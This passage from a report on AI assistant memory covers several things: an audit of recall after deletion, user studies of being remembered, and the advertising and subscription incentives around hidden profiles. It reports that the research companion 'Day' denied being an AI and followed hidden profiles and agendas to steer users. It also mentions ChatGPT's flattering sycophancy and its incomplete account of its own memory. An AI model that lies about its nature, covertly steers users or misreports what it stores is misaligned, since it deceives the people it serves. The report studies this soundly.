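Jarin and colleagues next deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, waited 48 hours and repeated the questions. The results are shares of answers that disclosed the planted fact, so they can't be compared directly with the attribute counts above. In the table, "before" means they had deleted only the chats.

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, before | Ordinary chats, after | Pasted notes, before | Pasted notes, after |
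|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |

ChatGPT did worst after deletion. It could still describe the persona's coming out, estrangement from their parents, work visa and ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease. Emptying the list of saved memories reduced its disclosures by only about a quarter, so most of what it recalled must have come from outside that list. This supports the finding that memory pages leave out some of what an assistant remembers, and it doesn't rely on anyone's count of what was on the page.

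The audit does not show that ChatGPT keeps deleted information permanently. OpenAI says that deletions can take time to spread through its systems. When a user turns off the setting for chat history, the company schedules what ChatGPT learned from past chats for deletion within 30 days, so two days may have been too short a wait. OpenAI also tells users to clear the memory summary and archived chats, while the audit's instructions for ChatGPT mention only the chats and the saved memories. If the test accounts also had a summary, it may have survived. Repeating the questions after a month would show whether deletion was slow or incomplete. In the meantime, users see an empty memory list even though ChatGPT can still use the information they deleted.

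Copilot's results are the strangest. Deletion made almost no difference after ordinary chats, but the same steps removed nearly everything after pasted notes. A fixed design is unlikely to produce both results. The deletion may have failed once without anyone noticing, or Microsoft may have changed the product between the two tests. Until someone repeats the experiment, the 23.8% is weak evidence of how Copilot normally behaves.

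"Complete deletion" is the wrong description for Replika, because a user cannot delete the whole message history without deleting the account, according to Replika's *Can I delete my conversations*. The testers could have emptied the Memory tab, but the conversations would have stayed, along with whatever the "deeper system" had drawn from them. The 13.4% therefore reflects a missing control more than a broken one. Replika also says on another page that its memory works "without retaining a permanent record of your conversations", which is hard to reconcile with a history that lasts as long as the account.

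Gemini's score of zero is a reason to doubt the earlier comparison. The option to delete all its memories was unavailable, so the testers could only delete the chats, as they had before measuring the gap. Yet Gemini disclosed planted facts in 10.3% of its answers the first time and in none the second. The most likely explanation is timing, since MemoryPlugin reports that deleted chats stop influencing Gemini "after a short delay". If the testers questioned Gemini sooner after deleting the chats in the first round, some of its 30.1-point gap came from chats that Google had not finished deleting. The same could be true of ChatGPT, though its later results suggest that any delay there is longer.

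### Whether recall proves storage

An assistant that gives the right answer might have guessed it. That is unlikely for a rare value, such as an illness or a visa, but less so for a persona's gender or language. Questioning a fresh account that had never had the conversations would show how often guesses succeed. The test of Gemini after deletion comes close to this, and Gemini's direct answers disclosed nothing. Jarin and colleagues also counted wrong answers separately, so wrong guesses did not count as disclosures. Guessing could have added a few attributes, but it can't explain a gap of 26.

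A more serious problem is that one note can answer several questions. The 83 attributes include marital status, relationship status, number of family members and household make-up. If a page listed "lives with her husband and two children", an assistant could answer questions on all four from that line, but someone checking the page might count only some of them. The assistant would then appear to hold information missing from the page, even though it had only made obvious inferences from what was there. This probably inflates the gap somewhat. The problem matters less for a history of drug use, which does not follow from anything else.

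Repeated questioning also raises the count. Specific questions recovered 71.1% of the attributes, but ChatGPT disclosed the planted fact in only 35.0% of its answers to those questions. Both figures can be correct only if a single disclosure was enough to count an attribute as recovered. "ChatGPT recalled 59 facts" therefore means that it produced each fact at least once over several attempts, and a user who asked once would have got fewer.

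Other errors make the gap look too small. With all its memory intact, Replika never gave the persona's legal name when asked directly, but gave it three times in four when the testers made the request sound urgent. In a separate experiment, Gemini included 59 of the 83 attributes at least once in emails to an outsider, more than twice as many as it had disclosed when asked directly. That experiment used pasted notes and left the chats in place, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. It still shows that a refusal or an answer of "I don't know" is weak evidence that an assistant has forgotten.

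A language model, GPT-4.1, judged whether each answer disclosed the planted fact. Relying on a model is a limited weakness here because it was given the correct value and only had to check for a match. Two people independently labeled 500 of the answers and settled their few disagreements, and the model's labels matched theirs 99% of the time.

The questioning may have interfered with the results. It ran to about 62,000 turns, compared with about 3,400 in the original conversations. When an assistant stated the persona's blood type in one round, it created a new chat containing that fact, which its memory might have drawn on in the next round. The testers deleted chats between rounds, but they were also testing whether deletion works.

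Two invented people are also a small and unusual sample. Each disclosed dozens of facts in about 13 conversations, including credit card numbers, a criminal record and details of self-harm. Real users reveal less, and more slowly. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Studie*, a German summary of research by Dash and colleagues, that 35% of the 80 people who donated their ChatGPT data to the researchers had health information in their saved memories. The audit can show that a page omits facts the assistant can recall, but not what share is missing from a typical person's page. That share might be larger for someone whose summary has to compress years of chats.

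Some of the results describe products that have changed. Anthropic replaced Claude's running summary with the list of topics around the time of the audit or soon after it, so Claude's zero can't be taken as a result for the current list. OpenAI introduced its new memory in June 2026, just as the testing began. The audit's deletion steps for ChatGPT refer to saved memories, so ChatGPT's 31.3 points probably describe the older list, and the summary that most users now see has not been tested in the same way.

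The audit also planted only facts that users had stated, so it did not check whether the pages leave out the assistant's own inferences. Those omissions are the most relevant to motive. Finding them would take a different experiment, because a tester has no list of what the system might have inferred to compare with the page.

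## Why being remembered feels intimate, and what seeing the profile does to that

Jarin and colleagues could test what an assistant recalls, but ordinary users have only their beliefs about its memory and the feeling they get when it brings up something they once told it. That feeling matters to the incentive claim because a company has a reason to hide users' profiles if reading them spoils a pleasant sense of being known. The company loses little by showing the profiles if users are indifferent to what they read.

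### What users believe

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in Chinese, using ChatGPT's memory as the main example. (A RAG system looks up stored text and passes it to the model.) The participants, aged 19 to 27, came from fields such as engineering, design and the life sciences. They had four different ideas of what memory is.

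Some users thought the assistant's memory lasted only as long as one chat, so they opened a new window when they wanted the model to drop a bad instruction. Others thought their conversations went into the model's training data, and worried that other users might then see private material. A third group described something close to the real design. One of them imagined a system that summarizes what the user says, picks out the important points and puts them in a separate "memory". The rest said they did not know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

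A few of these answers may have been outdated rather than wrong. ChatGPT kept no memory between chats until 2024, and several participants listed GPT-3.5 among the models they used. The belief about training confuses memory with training, though OpenAI may train on memories if the user's settings allow it. The belief that every new chat starts fresh harms legibility most, because someone who holds it has no reason to look for a memory page, however good the page is.

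Frequent use does not ensure that people know what an assistant remembers about them. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of whom used assistants at least twice a week. One participant, who is hard of hearing, learned during the interview that assistants can remember past chats. Another had memory switched on but had never checked what it stored.

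Others knew about memory and didn't want it. A blind former subscriber preferred not to be remembered. A participant with multiple sclerosis and an anxiety disorder used ChatGPT without an account so that it could not build a profile and then "give me an evaluation of who I am". A memory page would not have reassured this participant, because it would have shown the evaluation.

Seven of the 12 participants welcomed memory, mainly because it saved them from explaining their disability repeatedly. "It feels like it knows me better," one said. But the assistant could also use its memory clumsily. One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepare drinks in the morning. After that, whenever the assistant suggested a glass of water before bed, it added a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap.

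The most useful finding for the question of motive is that what people told assistants varied with whom they had in mind. Six participants, thinking of the patient, non-judging program in the chat, found it easier to tell an assistant about their disability than to tell people. Three, thinking of the company that stores the data, told assistants less than they would tell a person they trusted. Some in the first group also knew about the company, but it did not affect what they said about disability. A page that lists stored facts may well remind people of the company, though nobody has tested whether it does. If so, a clearer view of memory could make people confide less.

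### What the experiments on recall have found

Psychologists have two old ideas about why people confide, and they imply opposite effects when the listener remembers. Social penetration theory holds that relationships deepen as people gradually reveal more about themselves, weighing the rewards against the risks. On this view, a listener who remembers last week's worry makes it easier to say more this week. The other idea is that people tell secrets to a "stranger on the train" because they will never meet again. An assistant with memory can seem like that stranger even though it keeps records that no friend could match.

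An early study, *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions* (2023), reports that a chatbot seemed more intelligent and engaging when it referred to what users had said before, whether it quoted or paraphrased them. These references could also raise privacy concerns.

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested the two ideas against each other with 127 Americans, who each had two short chats with a chatbot about a day apart. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a friendly companion that would remember what they shared, and to the rest as a friendly stranger that would not. One chat was about hobbies and the other about loneliness and lost relationships, in random order. Afterwards participants rated their comfort, enjoyment and honesty on seven-point scales.

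When the questions about loneliness came first, people were more comfortable with the stranger (5.96 against 5.20). When hobbies came first, that difference disappeared, and people enjoyed the later talk about loneliness more with the companion (5.70 against 4.77) and had a stronger desire to keep using it. One participant said that starting with books and music had made it easier to open up afterwards.

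The difference in comfort arose in the first chat, when the companion had nothing to remember yet, so it must have come from how the chatbot described itself. Participants relaxed because the stranger said it would forget what they typed. This was false, because the researchers logged everything that both groups typed, though they did not read it.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when a product is open about keeping a record, but it gives the incentive claim only thin support. The stranger also told people that forgetting would help it "remain judgement free", so the effect may come as much from that promise as from memory. The study found a change in how some people felt, but averaged over both chats and both topics, comfort did not differ significantly between the two versions. Neither did honesty or the number of words people typed, so there was no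 clear change in what people revealed.

In a longer study, *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026), 24 university students talked to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The agent searched earlier conversations at every turn and opened each session after the first by referring to the previous one. After each session, the students answered ten questions, such as how well the agent remembered them and how comfortable they were with personal topics.

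The researchers then asked whether a student who felt better remembered than usual in one session was more comfortable disclosing things in the next. Their model amounts to this:

*comfort next session = personal baseline + 0.165 × perceived memory now + a share of comfort now + a trend over time*

One extra point of perceived memory on the seven-point scale went with about a sixth of a point more comfort next time (p = 0.001). The researchers tested 20 such links between ratings, so about one would probably have passed the usual 5% threshold by luck, but this one passed easily. Each extra point of comfort went with 0.497 points more enjoyment. Multiplying the two figures gives 0.082, the estimated effect of perceived memory on later enjoyment through disclosure. The direct effect was practically zero. On this reading, people enjoy being remembered mainly because it leads to more personal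 conversation.

That reading calls for caution. Every student talked to the same agent with its memory on, so the study has no comparison with an agent that forgets. The score for perceived memory averaged two answers, and one was about whether the agent "understands me", which is close to perceived intimacy. The students reported comfort with disclosure, which is not the same as disclosing. They also rated comfort and enjoyment after the same session, so the link between the two may run the other way, with students feeling free to talk because they were enjoying themselves.

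Sumida and colleagues also found that students who had enjoyed a session, or felt familiar with the agent, rated its memory higher the next day. The feeling of being remembered is therefore partly a result of the relationship, as well as a cause of it. But one of the students interviewed stopped trying to build a relationship with InteLLA, and treated the sessions as speaking practice, after it forgot their cat's name and repeated its questions.

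### A large trial with memory switched on and off

The best test of cause and effect is a trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. For four weeks, participants talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday.

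The researchers varied three things at random. About half the participants got a model with memory, which worked much as it does in commercial products. Another model summarized each conversation, and the summaries went into the system prompt of later ones. The rest used a model that started fresh each day. Half of all participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the others debated government policy. The researchers also made the model warmer or colder by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The warm versions expressed personality and feelings and showed interest in the relationship, while the cold ones were formal and avoided all this.

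People whose AI had memory noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, they gave an average answer of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 from people whose AI had no memory. Memory made surprisingly little difference to anything else.

| Outcome | Memory on, compared with off | Warm model, compared with cold |
|---|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +2.98 points | +14.48 points |
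| AI seems conscious | +4.53 points | +11.01 points |
| Engaging | No significant effect | +7.40 points |
| Likeable | No significant effect | +5.44 points |
| Helpful | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Emotional and social health | No significant effect | No significant effect |

(The points are on scales from 0 to 100. Health was measured separately, with standard questionnaires.)

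Memory pushed people slightly towards seeing the model as a friend, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. Warmth had nearly five times the effect, and it also produced some of the impression of memory by itself. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13.2 points more personalized than those with a cold one.

That result helps explain the students' ratings of InteLLA. A friendly manner makes people feel known, and people who feel known are likely to credit a system for remembering them. Studies that measure only that feeling will tend to overstate memory's contribution.

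The trial fits poorly with the claim that companies have a commercial incentive to hide how their assistants remember users. If perceived intimacy comes mostly from tone, a company could show users every stored note and keep most of the intimacy. The warm models also left people sadder when the conversations ended and more eager to seek AI companionship in future, and a company can produce those effects without keeping a profile.

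The trial has several limits, however. Kirk and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with bonuses for completing each week, so they could not learn whether memory makes people return without being paid. The trial also lasted only four weeks, while ChatGPT can now draw on years of chats. Half of the participants spent the month on policy debates, which offer less opportunity for intimacy. The trial used a small Llama model with a set of summaries, which may have used remembered information less skillfully than current products do.

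People in every group reported high comfort with sharing personal thoughts with a machine, averaging 68.2 out of 100.

### The "Day" study

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) let people read what a system had written about them, which none of the experiments above did. They built a companion called Day, let 22 adults talk to it over several weeks, and then showed each of them the hidden profile that had guided its replies.

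Day used two models. Before each session, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro spent 30 to 40 seconds reading the whole history of chats with that person. It then wrote an updated psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, a selection of memories, and goals for the coming conversation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the replies, with this text in its context window for every message. Day therefore had a form of synthesized memory, but one that also included an explicit agenda.

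Day also used one of two conversational strategies. In "vertical" mode it kept asking about a subject even when the person gave evasive answers, and in "horizontal" mode it acted "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched modes on fixed dates, so 18 of the 22 people experienced both without knowing why Day had changed.

Participants knew from the consent form that Day was an AI that mimicked a human, but Day had instructions to present itself as a person. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day replied that it was not an AI and asked whether she was feeling all right.

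The participants were mostly in their twenties and came from more than a dozen countries. The researchers found them through personal contacts. They had to complete only eight five-minute sessions but spent an average of 3.4 hours chatting. One person wrote 352 messages.

Thirteen of the 22 interviewees said they became more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details. One compared its follow-up questions to a debrief after work. She had told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends, partly because she thought of the arrangement as temporary and expected Day to take her secrets "to the grave". She seems to have felt no conflict between enjoying being remembered and liking the idea that it would not last.

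Recall did not have this effect on everyone. One participant called the amount Day remembered "insane", since no friend would retain so much. Eight of the 22 deliberately limited what they shared. The researchers had warned participants that other people might read their chats and asked them to talk as if they were in a coffee shop, so some of that caution came from the study's instructions. The figure of 13 comes from interviews, and Yun and colleagues had no version of Day without memory for comparison.

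Participants saw the system in stages during an interview of about 40 minutes. They spent the first 20 minutes going through their own chats and picking out moments that struck them, then ten minutes reading anonymous extracts from other people's conversations. Many began to notice patterns in the extracts, and a reply that had seemed personal looked less so next to a similar one written for a stranger. The interviewer opened the profile, the advice, the memories and the goals only after that.

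The profiles interpreted participants' emotions and habits. One described "deep-seated guilt" and a habit of hiding difficulties so as not to disappoint others. Day's corresponding goals were to explore where the guilt came from and how it affected the person's relationships. Another participant had joked that the coffee she drank every day and disliked was "liquid responsibility". Day's notes interpreted this as a ritual with emotional significance and made it a subject for future conversations. They also advised Day to respond to her self-deprecating jokes with gentle validation, because she used them to invite closer conversation.

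All 22 saw their conversations differently after this, but they disagreed about what they had seen. One woman concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A man approved of the strategy, saying that without one he would have been talking to "a wet blanket". Another participant did not care, and said that nobody needs to know how a vacuum cleaner works to use one.

After the reveal, 11 participants went back over moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day noticed a reluctance to go deeper, but Day was in the mode that never goes deeper. Three laughed at themselves for changing their behavior to influence it. Yet 16 still credited Day with responding to them, and many kept saying that it "wanted" things. For most of them, the reveal changed how they explained the experience but did not take the experience away.

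The reactions also went beyond wanting to see more or less. The woman who called Day a mastermind had felt dragged along at its pace, and thought seeing its plan during the chats would have helped. The man who approved of the strategy would rather not have known about it, because he expected to spend later conversations looking for it. Twelve participants wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

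Yun and colleagues propose translucent design, or transparency on demand. When asked, the system would state what it remembers, what it is trying to do and where its limits lie, but it would not keep interrupting the conversation with this information. Users could change any of these in the chat. Yun and colleagues argue that people can know a companion is engineered and still enjoy treating it as a companion, much as they enjoy a film. Constant reminders would spoil this for people like the man who feared the hooks, but never showing the information would fail people like the woman who wanted to see the plan.

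The proposal suits these 22 people because by the end of the interview they all knew there was something to ask for. The participant who had never heard of assistant memory would not have asked, and neither would anyone who believes that a new chat erases what the assistant remembers. On-demand disclosure also has to be complete, and in the audit ChatGPT's own account of its memory was incomplete. A short notice at the start, with the full text one click away, would deal with the first problem. The second requires the company to show the stored text itself instead of letting the model describe it.

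It is debatable how closely Day resembles a commercial assistant. The reveal showed participants a profile, a set of goals, a strategy and a pretense of being human, all within minutes, and they commented mostly on the goals and the strategy. None of the six sections that Rehberger recovered from ChatGPT in 2025 contained goals or a strategy of this kind. Someone who finds a list of hobbies on a memory page may react very differently from the woman who found a mastermind.

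The study's main limitation is that it did not measure whether people would stop using the product. It recorded only how they felt and what they wanted, so it cannot show how disclosure would affect revenue from returning users. Some who felt manipulated might have left, while others might have stayed longer if they could have told Day to slow down.

### A profile that its makers decided to hide

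At least one company appears to have tried showing people their profiles and changed its mind. In April 2025 Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, wrote on X that when his team first released memory, it had planned to let users "see and edit their profiles", but soon found that "people are ridiculously sensitive". Users objected when told that they had narcissistic tendencies, and the team "had to hide it". Willison reproduced the remark on his blog on 29 April.

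Willison presents Parakhin's remark as one about Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which had its own chatbot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* says it was about ChatGPT. Bing is much more likely, because Parakhin said "we" and had worked at Microsoft, not OpenAI. The article also wrongly places him at Spotify, whereas Latent Space introduces him in an interview as the chief technology officer of Shopify. His remark is therefore not good evidence of why OpenAI shows a summary instead of the full profile.

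The confusion probably arose because Parakhin was also commenting on a controversy about ChatGPT. That month, an update had made it flatter users so heavily that OpenAI promised to tone it down. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, quotes another sentence in which Parakhin attributed the "extreme sycophancy" to the same sensitivity. Parakhin thought a model with detailed information about a user would produce unwelcome statements, so companies train it to please. OpenAI instead said it had given too much weight to whether users liked a response, as Goedecke adds in a later note. Both explanations could be true, but Parakhin's account of another company's training is weaker evidence than his account of his own team's decision.

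Companies seldom explain why they withhold something, but he was involved in this decision and has described it. He says that a readable profile existed, that the team first planned to show it, and that they hid it because of how users reacted. He did not give technical difficulty as the reason, so this was deliberate withholding in the sense used earlier.

His stated motive was to avoid giving offence, and he did not mention revenue, engagement or advertising. The Decoder quotes him as saying that he fought with his team about it until they showed him his own profile, which "triggered me something awful". It sounds as though his own discomfort persuaded him, rather than concern about sales. Still, a company also has commercial reasons to avoid upsetting its users, and either motive would have led to the same decision. A few sentences on social media, written from memory and without figures,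 aren't enough to tell which one did.

His example, "has narcissistic tendencies", is a judgment that nobody had told the system. The audit of memory pages could not test for this kind of inference. Recalling a cat's name makes an assistant seem attentive, but drawing conclusions about its user's character can make it seem more like an examiner, as it did to the participant who refused to open an account.

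The team could also have spared people's feelings without hiding the profile, by stopping the system from writing such judgments or letting users delete them. Parakhin doesn't say in the quoted posts whether the hidden text went on shaping answers. If it did, a wrong guess about someone's character could have affected the replies they got, and they wouldn't have known it existed or been able to correct it.

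## How memory earns money and what disclosure would cost

Parakhin says his team hid its profiles because they upset people. Hiding them may also have been good for business, depending on how memory makes money. Memory can keep subscribers paying, make switching to a rival feel like starting over, help choose advertisements, and supply training data. Letting users read everything an assistant remembers about them would put only some of that income at risk.

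### Subscriptions

An assistant that remembers a user's job, diet and current projects can give better answers to shorter questions, which gives the user a reason to keep paying for it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) quotes OpenAI making this pitch: "The more you use it, the more useful it becomes". In 2025, OpenAI released memory of all past chats to paying customers about two months before it gave free users a lighter version. It may have done this to sell subscriptions, or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone.

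OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025, before ChatGPT carried advertisements, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI has projected about $35 billion for 2026.

None of these companies has published how many subscribers it would lose without memory, so outsiders don't know how much of this income depends on it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory did not make a model significantly more engaging, but the participants were paid to come back.

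Subscriptions give a company little reason to hide an assistant's memory. A subscriber who finds a mistake in a profile can correct it and get better answers, and one who finds the profile accurate may value the product more. Flattery may be an exception. Columbia Journalism Review cites a paper in *Science* in which users rated sycophantic answers more highly and were more willing to reuse the models that gave them. If an assistant uses its memory to flatter people, a user who can read the note behind a compliment may stop believing it.

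### The cost of starting again with a rival

Someone who leaves ChatGPT for another assistant has to explain their work, family and preferences again, unless the new product can import the old one's memory. Economists call this extra effort a switching cost.

Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop organized with the Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud business, explains why this cost may grow. It describes a personalized service as combining knowledge of the person with an algorithm that can reason about it. For most of the internet's history, the algorithm was scarce. Now several companies have models that can reason about a calendar or a medical note, so the company that knows the customer best has the advantage. The companies in the best position to collect that knowledge also gain the most from keeping it in their own systems.

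The workshop's example of the alternative is a student called Alice, who has spent months learning mathematics in one app. When she moves to another, she gives it access to a record of what she has mastered and how she likes to learn, so it can teach her at the right level on the first day. Alice and the new app both benefit, but the old app loses a customer it might otherwise have kept.

Switching costs give companies a better reason to withhold memory than subscriptions do, because users who can read their profile can also copy it into a competitor's product. Willison could have used the profile he recovered from ChatGPT to tell any other assistant about himself. A short summary gives a rival less information than the full text.

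Still, a company that wanted to trap its users would also have to withhold their conversations. ChatGPT users can export theirs, and a rival's model could build a new profile from the export. Zaman and Hoque found that by September 2026 the export no longer seemed to contain memory entries. A company might remove them to protect its lead, but they might also disappear if engineers replaced a list with a different system and didn't update the export.

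The workshop report argues from incentives and does not estimate how much the switching cost is worth. It also acknowledges that earlier attempts to give people control of their data struggled to attract users, partly because people had to host it themselves. Customer demand for portability has so far been too weak to make it standard.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. Adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan, see labeled ads below answers. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and reactions to ads. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit.

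If the user's settings allow it, ChatGPT "may save and use memories and reference recent chats when selecting an ad", according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. Users have one switch for personalized ads and another for whether those ads use past chats and memory. Users who turn personalization off still see ads, which OpenAI chooses based on the current conversation and basic details such as language and general location. OpenAI doesn't show ads in temporary chats, to people it believes are under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health and politics.

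The rules depend on where the user lives. OpenAI says personalized ads are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a system where users see only ads based on the current topic and a few other signals until they agree to more. The article doesn't name the countries, but it appeared in August 2026, the same month OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced advertising in 31 European countries.

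OpenAI does not give memories or conversations to advertisers, who learn only totals such as the number of clicks. It sells them ad space and uses what it knows about users to decide whose ad to show. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by August 2026 most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on results such as a purchase. OpenAI earns more from these bids when it correctly predicts who will respond. A memory that a user is renovating a kitchen can therefore bring in money even though no advertiser sees it.

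Memory may also reach the advertising system through ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI lists "personalized model responses" among the signals it can use when personalized ads are on. If ChatGPT remembers that a user has twins and mentions a double stroller in an answer about travel, the stroller becomes part of the conversation the system uses to pick an ad, even if the user didn't mention a stroller that day.

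Users can see some of this in a history of the ads they have seen, a list of topics used to make ads more relevant, and an explanation of why a particular ad appeared. OpenAI does not say whether the explanation identifies the memory that helped select the ad. When ads launched, the equivalent of the topics list told users their interests would appear there "as you interact and give feedback on ads", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls*. Such a list would show what people had clicked on or hidden, but might omit what ChatGPT had learned about them from conversation.

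ChatGPT's ad business passed $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks and $1 billion in less than 200 days. OpenAI's chief financial officer put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Annualized figures project recent revenue over a full year, so the $3 billion may reflect a few days of heavy shopping.

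ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $2 billion a year in ad revenue comes to less than $2 per user, though many users see no ads. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year. At these rates, OpenAI would need the ad revenue from more than a hundred ordinary users to replace one subscriber who left out of distrust. This gives OpenAI a reason to be cautious about hiding how ChatGPT remembers users, at least while subscriptions bring in so much more than ads.

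OpenAI says it does not optimize for time spent and puts users' trust ahead of revenue. In March 2026 it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" from the first ads, and in August it said its measures of trust had remained strong. It did not publish the measures or the results. The ads launched with a panel telling users that past chats and memory could shape the ads they saw, so OpenAI apparently saw no loss of trust after disclosing this much, though few users may have read the panel.

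Pressure to earn revenue is increasing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of adding users. That focus would make ad income more important, but it would also make losing a paying customer more expensive.

### Meta and Google

Meta earns money from its assistant without showing ads in the chat. In October 2025 it announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalize content and ads on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December. In Meta's example, someone who discusses hiking with Meta AI may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for ads. The change initially excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South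 Korea, and users elsewhere could opt out only by not talking to the assistant.

Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's revenue in 2024. Meta AI could show users a complete list of its memories without showing what their conversations were worth to the company. If a user mentions an interest in hiking, for example, the system that chooses ads on Instagram also uses that information, and the user would have to look outside the assistant to trace it.

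The commercial use of personal context arrived at Google in stages. In January 2026, Google announced an optional feature that connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search (Woodward, 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*). That month Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told reporters that Google had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Some months later another executive said the company was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*.

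Gmail was a more sensitive case, because Google had promised since 2017 not to base ads on people's messages. Fast Company Middle East's *Google promised not to show ads based on your emails*, published in August 2026, explains how information could get from an email to an ad without anyone scanning the inbox for advertisers. Suppose a user asks Google which car to buy. The AI checks Gmail to see what they drive now and mentions it in its answer. The answer is saved in the user's Search Services History, which Google uses to personalize ads. A spokesperson said at the time that Google was not using Gmail data for targeted ads, but would not rule out doing so in the future.

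Google changed its position in October. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that the updated privacy policy allows Google to personalize ads with information people share through Personal Intelligence. By default, Google still doesn't use Gmail, Drive or Photos to target ads, but that can change if users connect them to certain services. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains the change to advertisers, who may benefit from it in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. Users can disconnect their apps, but information Google has already saved may remain in their search history.

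Google's parent company, Alphabet, got 73% of its 2025 revenue of more than $400 billion from advertising. An analyst at the research firm Forrester told Fast Company that email reveals travel plans, purchases and life events, and often predicts behavior better than browsing history. In the same article, Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called it "unacceptable" that people had to rely on a journalist's questions to find out how their emails might relate to ads.

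Advertising in Gemini itself now looks likely. Horne (2026) reported in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to build it. The listing describes matching ads to context from several messages in a chat, which is a smaller step than using memory. Google later made the job title less explicit about advertising but did not change the description.

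### Companies that have turned advertising down

Anthropic promotes Claude as free of ads. Its first Super Bowl campaign mocked OpenAI's move into advertising, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The blog post *ChatGPT Now Has Ads. Here's What That Actually Means for Your Privacy* (Intelligibberish, 2026) gives the slogan as "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". A slogan is easier to withdraw than a contract, but a company that has spent millions of dollars on one would be embarrassed to go back on it.

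Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, tried advertising and then pulled back, partly because it worried about users' trust, according to The Keyword's *Google Outlines AI Ads Strategy as Gemini Hits 750M Users*. It evidently thought the loss of trust could outweigh the ad revenue.

Gemini's result in the audit by Jarin and colleagues weakens the link between these decisions and the gaps the audit found. Claude had no gap and ChatGPT had a wide one, which fits such a link, but the Gemini app's memory page was blank even though the app had no ads at the time. Google could have been preparing for ads, but a blank memory page would not have helped with that.

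### Training data

Conversations also help companies improve their models. A user who corrects an answer, rephrases a question or gives up supplies an example of what went wrong, and memory adds the background needed to judge whether an answer suited that person. OpenAI trains on such material. Google does too, using the interactions in Search Services History after removing personal information, according to Fast Company.

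No company reports income from training on user data, since the benefit is a better model for everyone. The stored profile is probably less useful for training than the conversations behind it, because it is a model-written summary. Showing users their profiles would reduce the supply of training data only if they then deleted their chats, said less or turned off training. Training therefore seems to give companies little incentive to hide memory, though a page that mentioned training beside each stored note might change users' behavior more than one that only listed the notes.

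### The defense of personalization and the case against it

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, offers the fullest defense of these practices. Its paper *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* starts from cognitive scientist Herbert Simon's observation that plentiful information makes attention scarce. Nobody can compare millions of products or read billions of web pages. A system that knows what someone wants can reduce the choices to a manageable number, and the person remains free to ignore its suggestions. On this view, memory increases users' autonomy because it helps them do what they set out to do.

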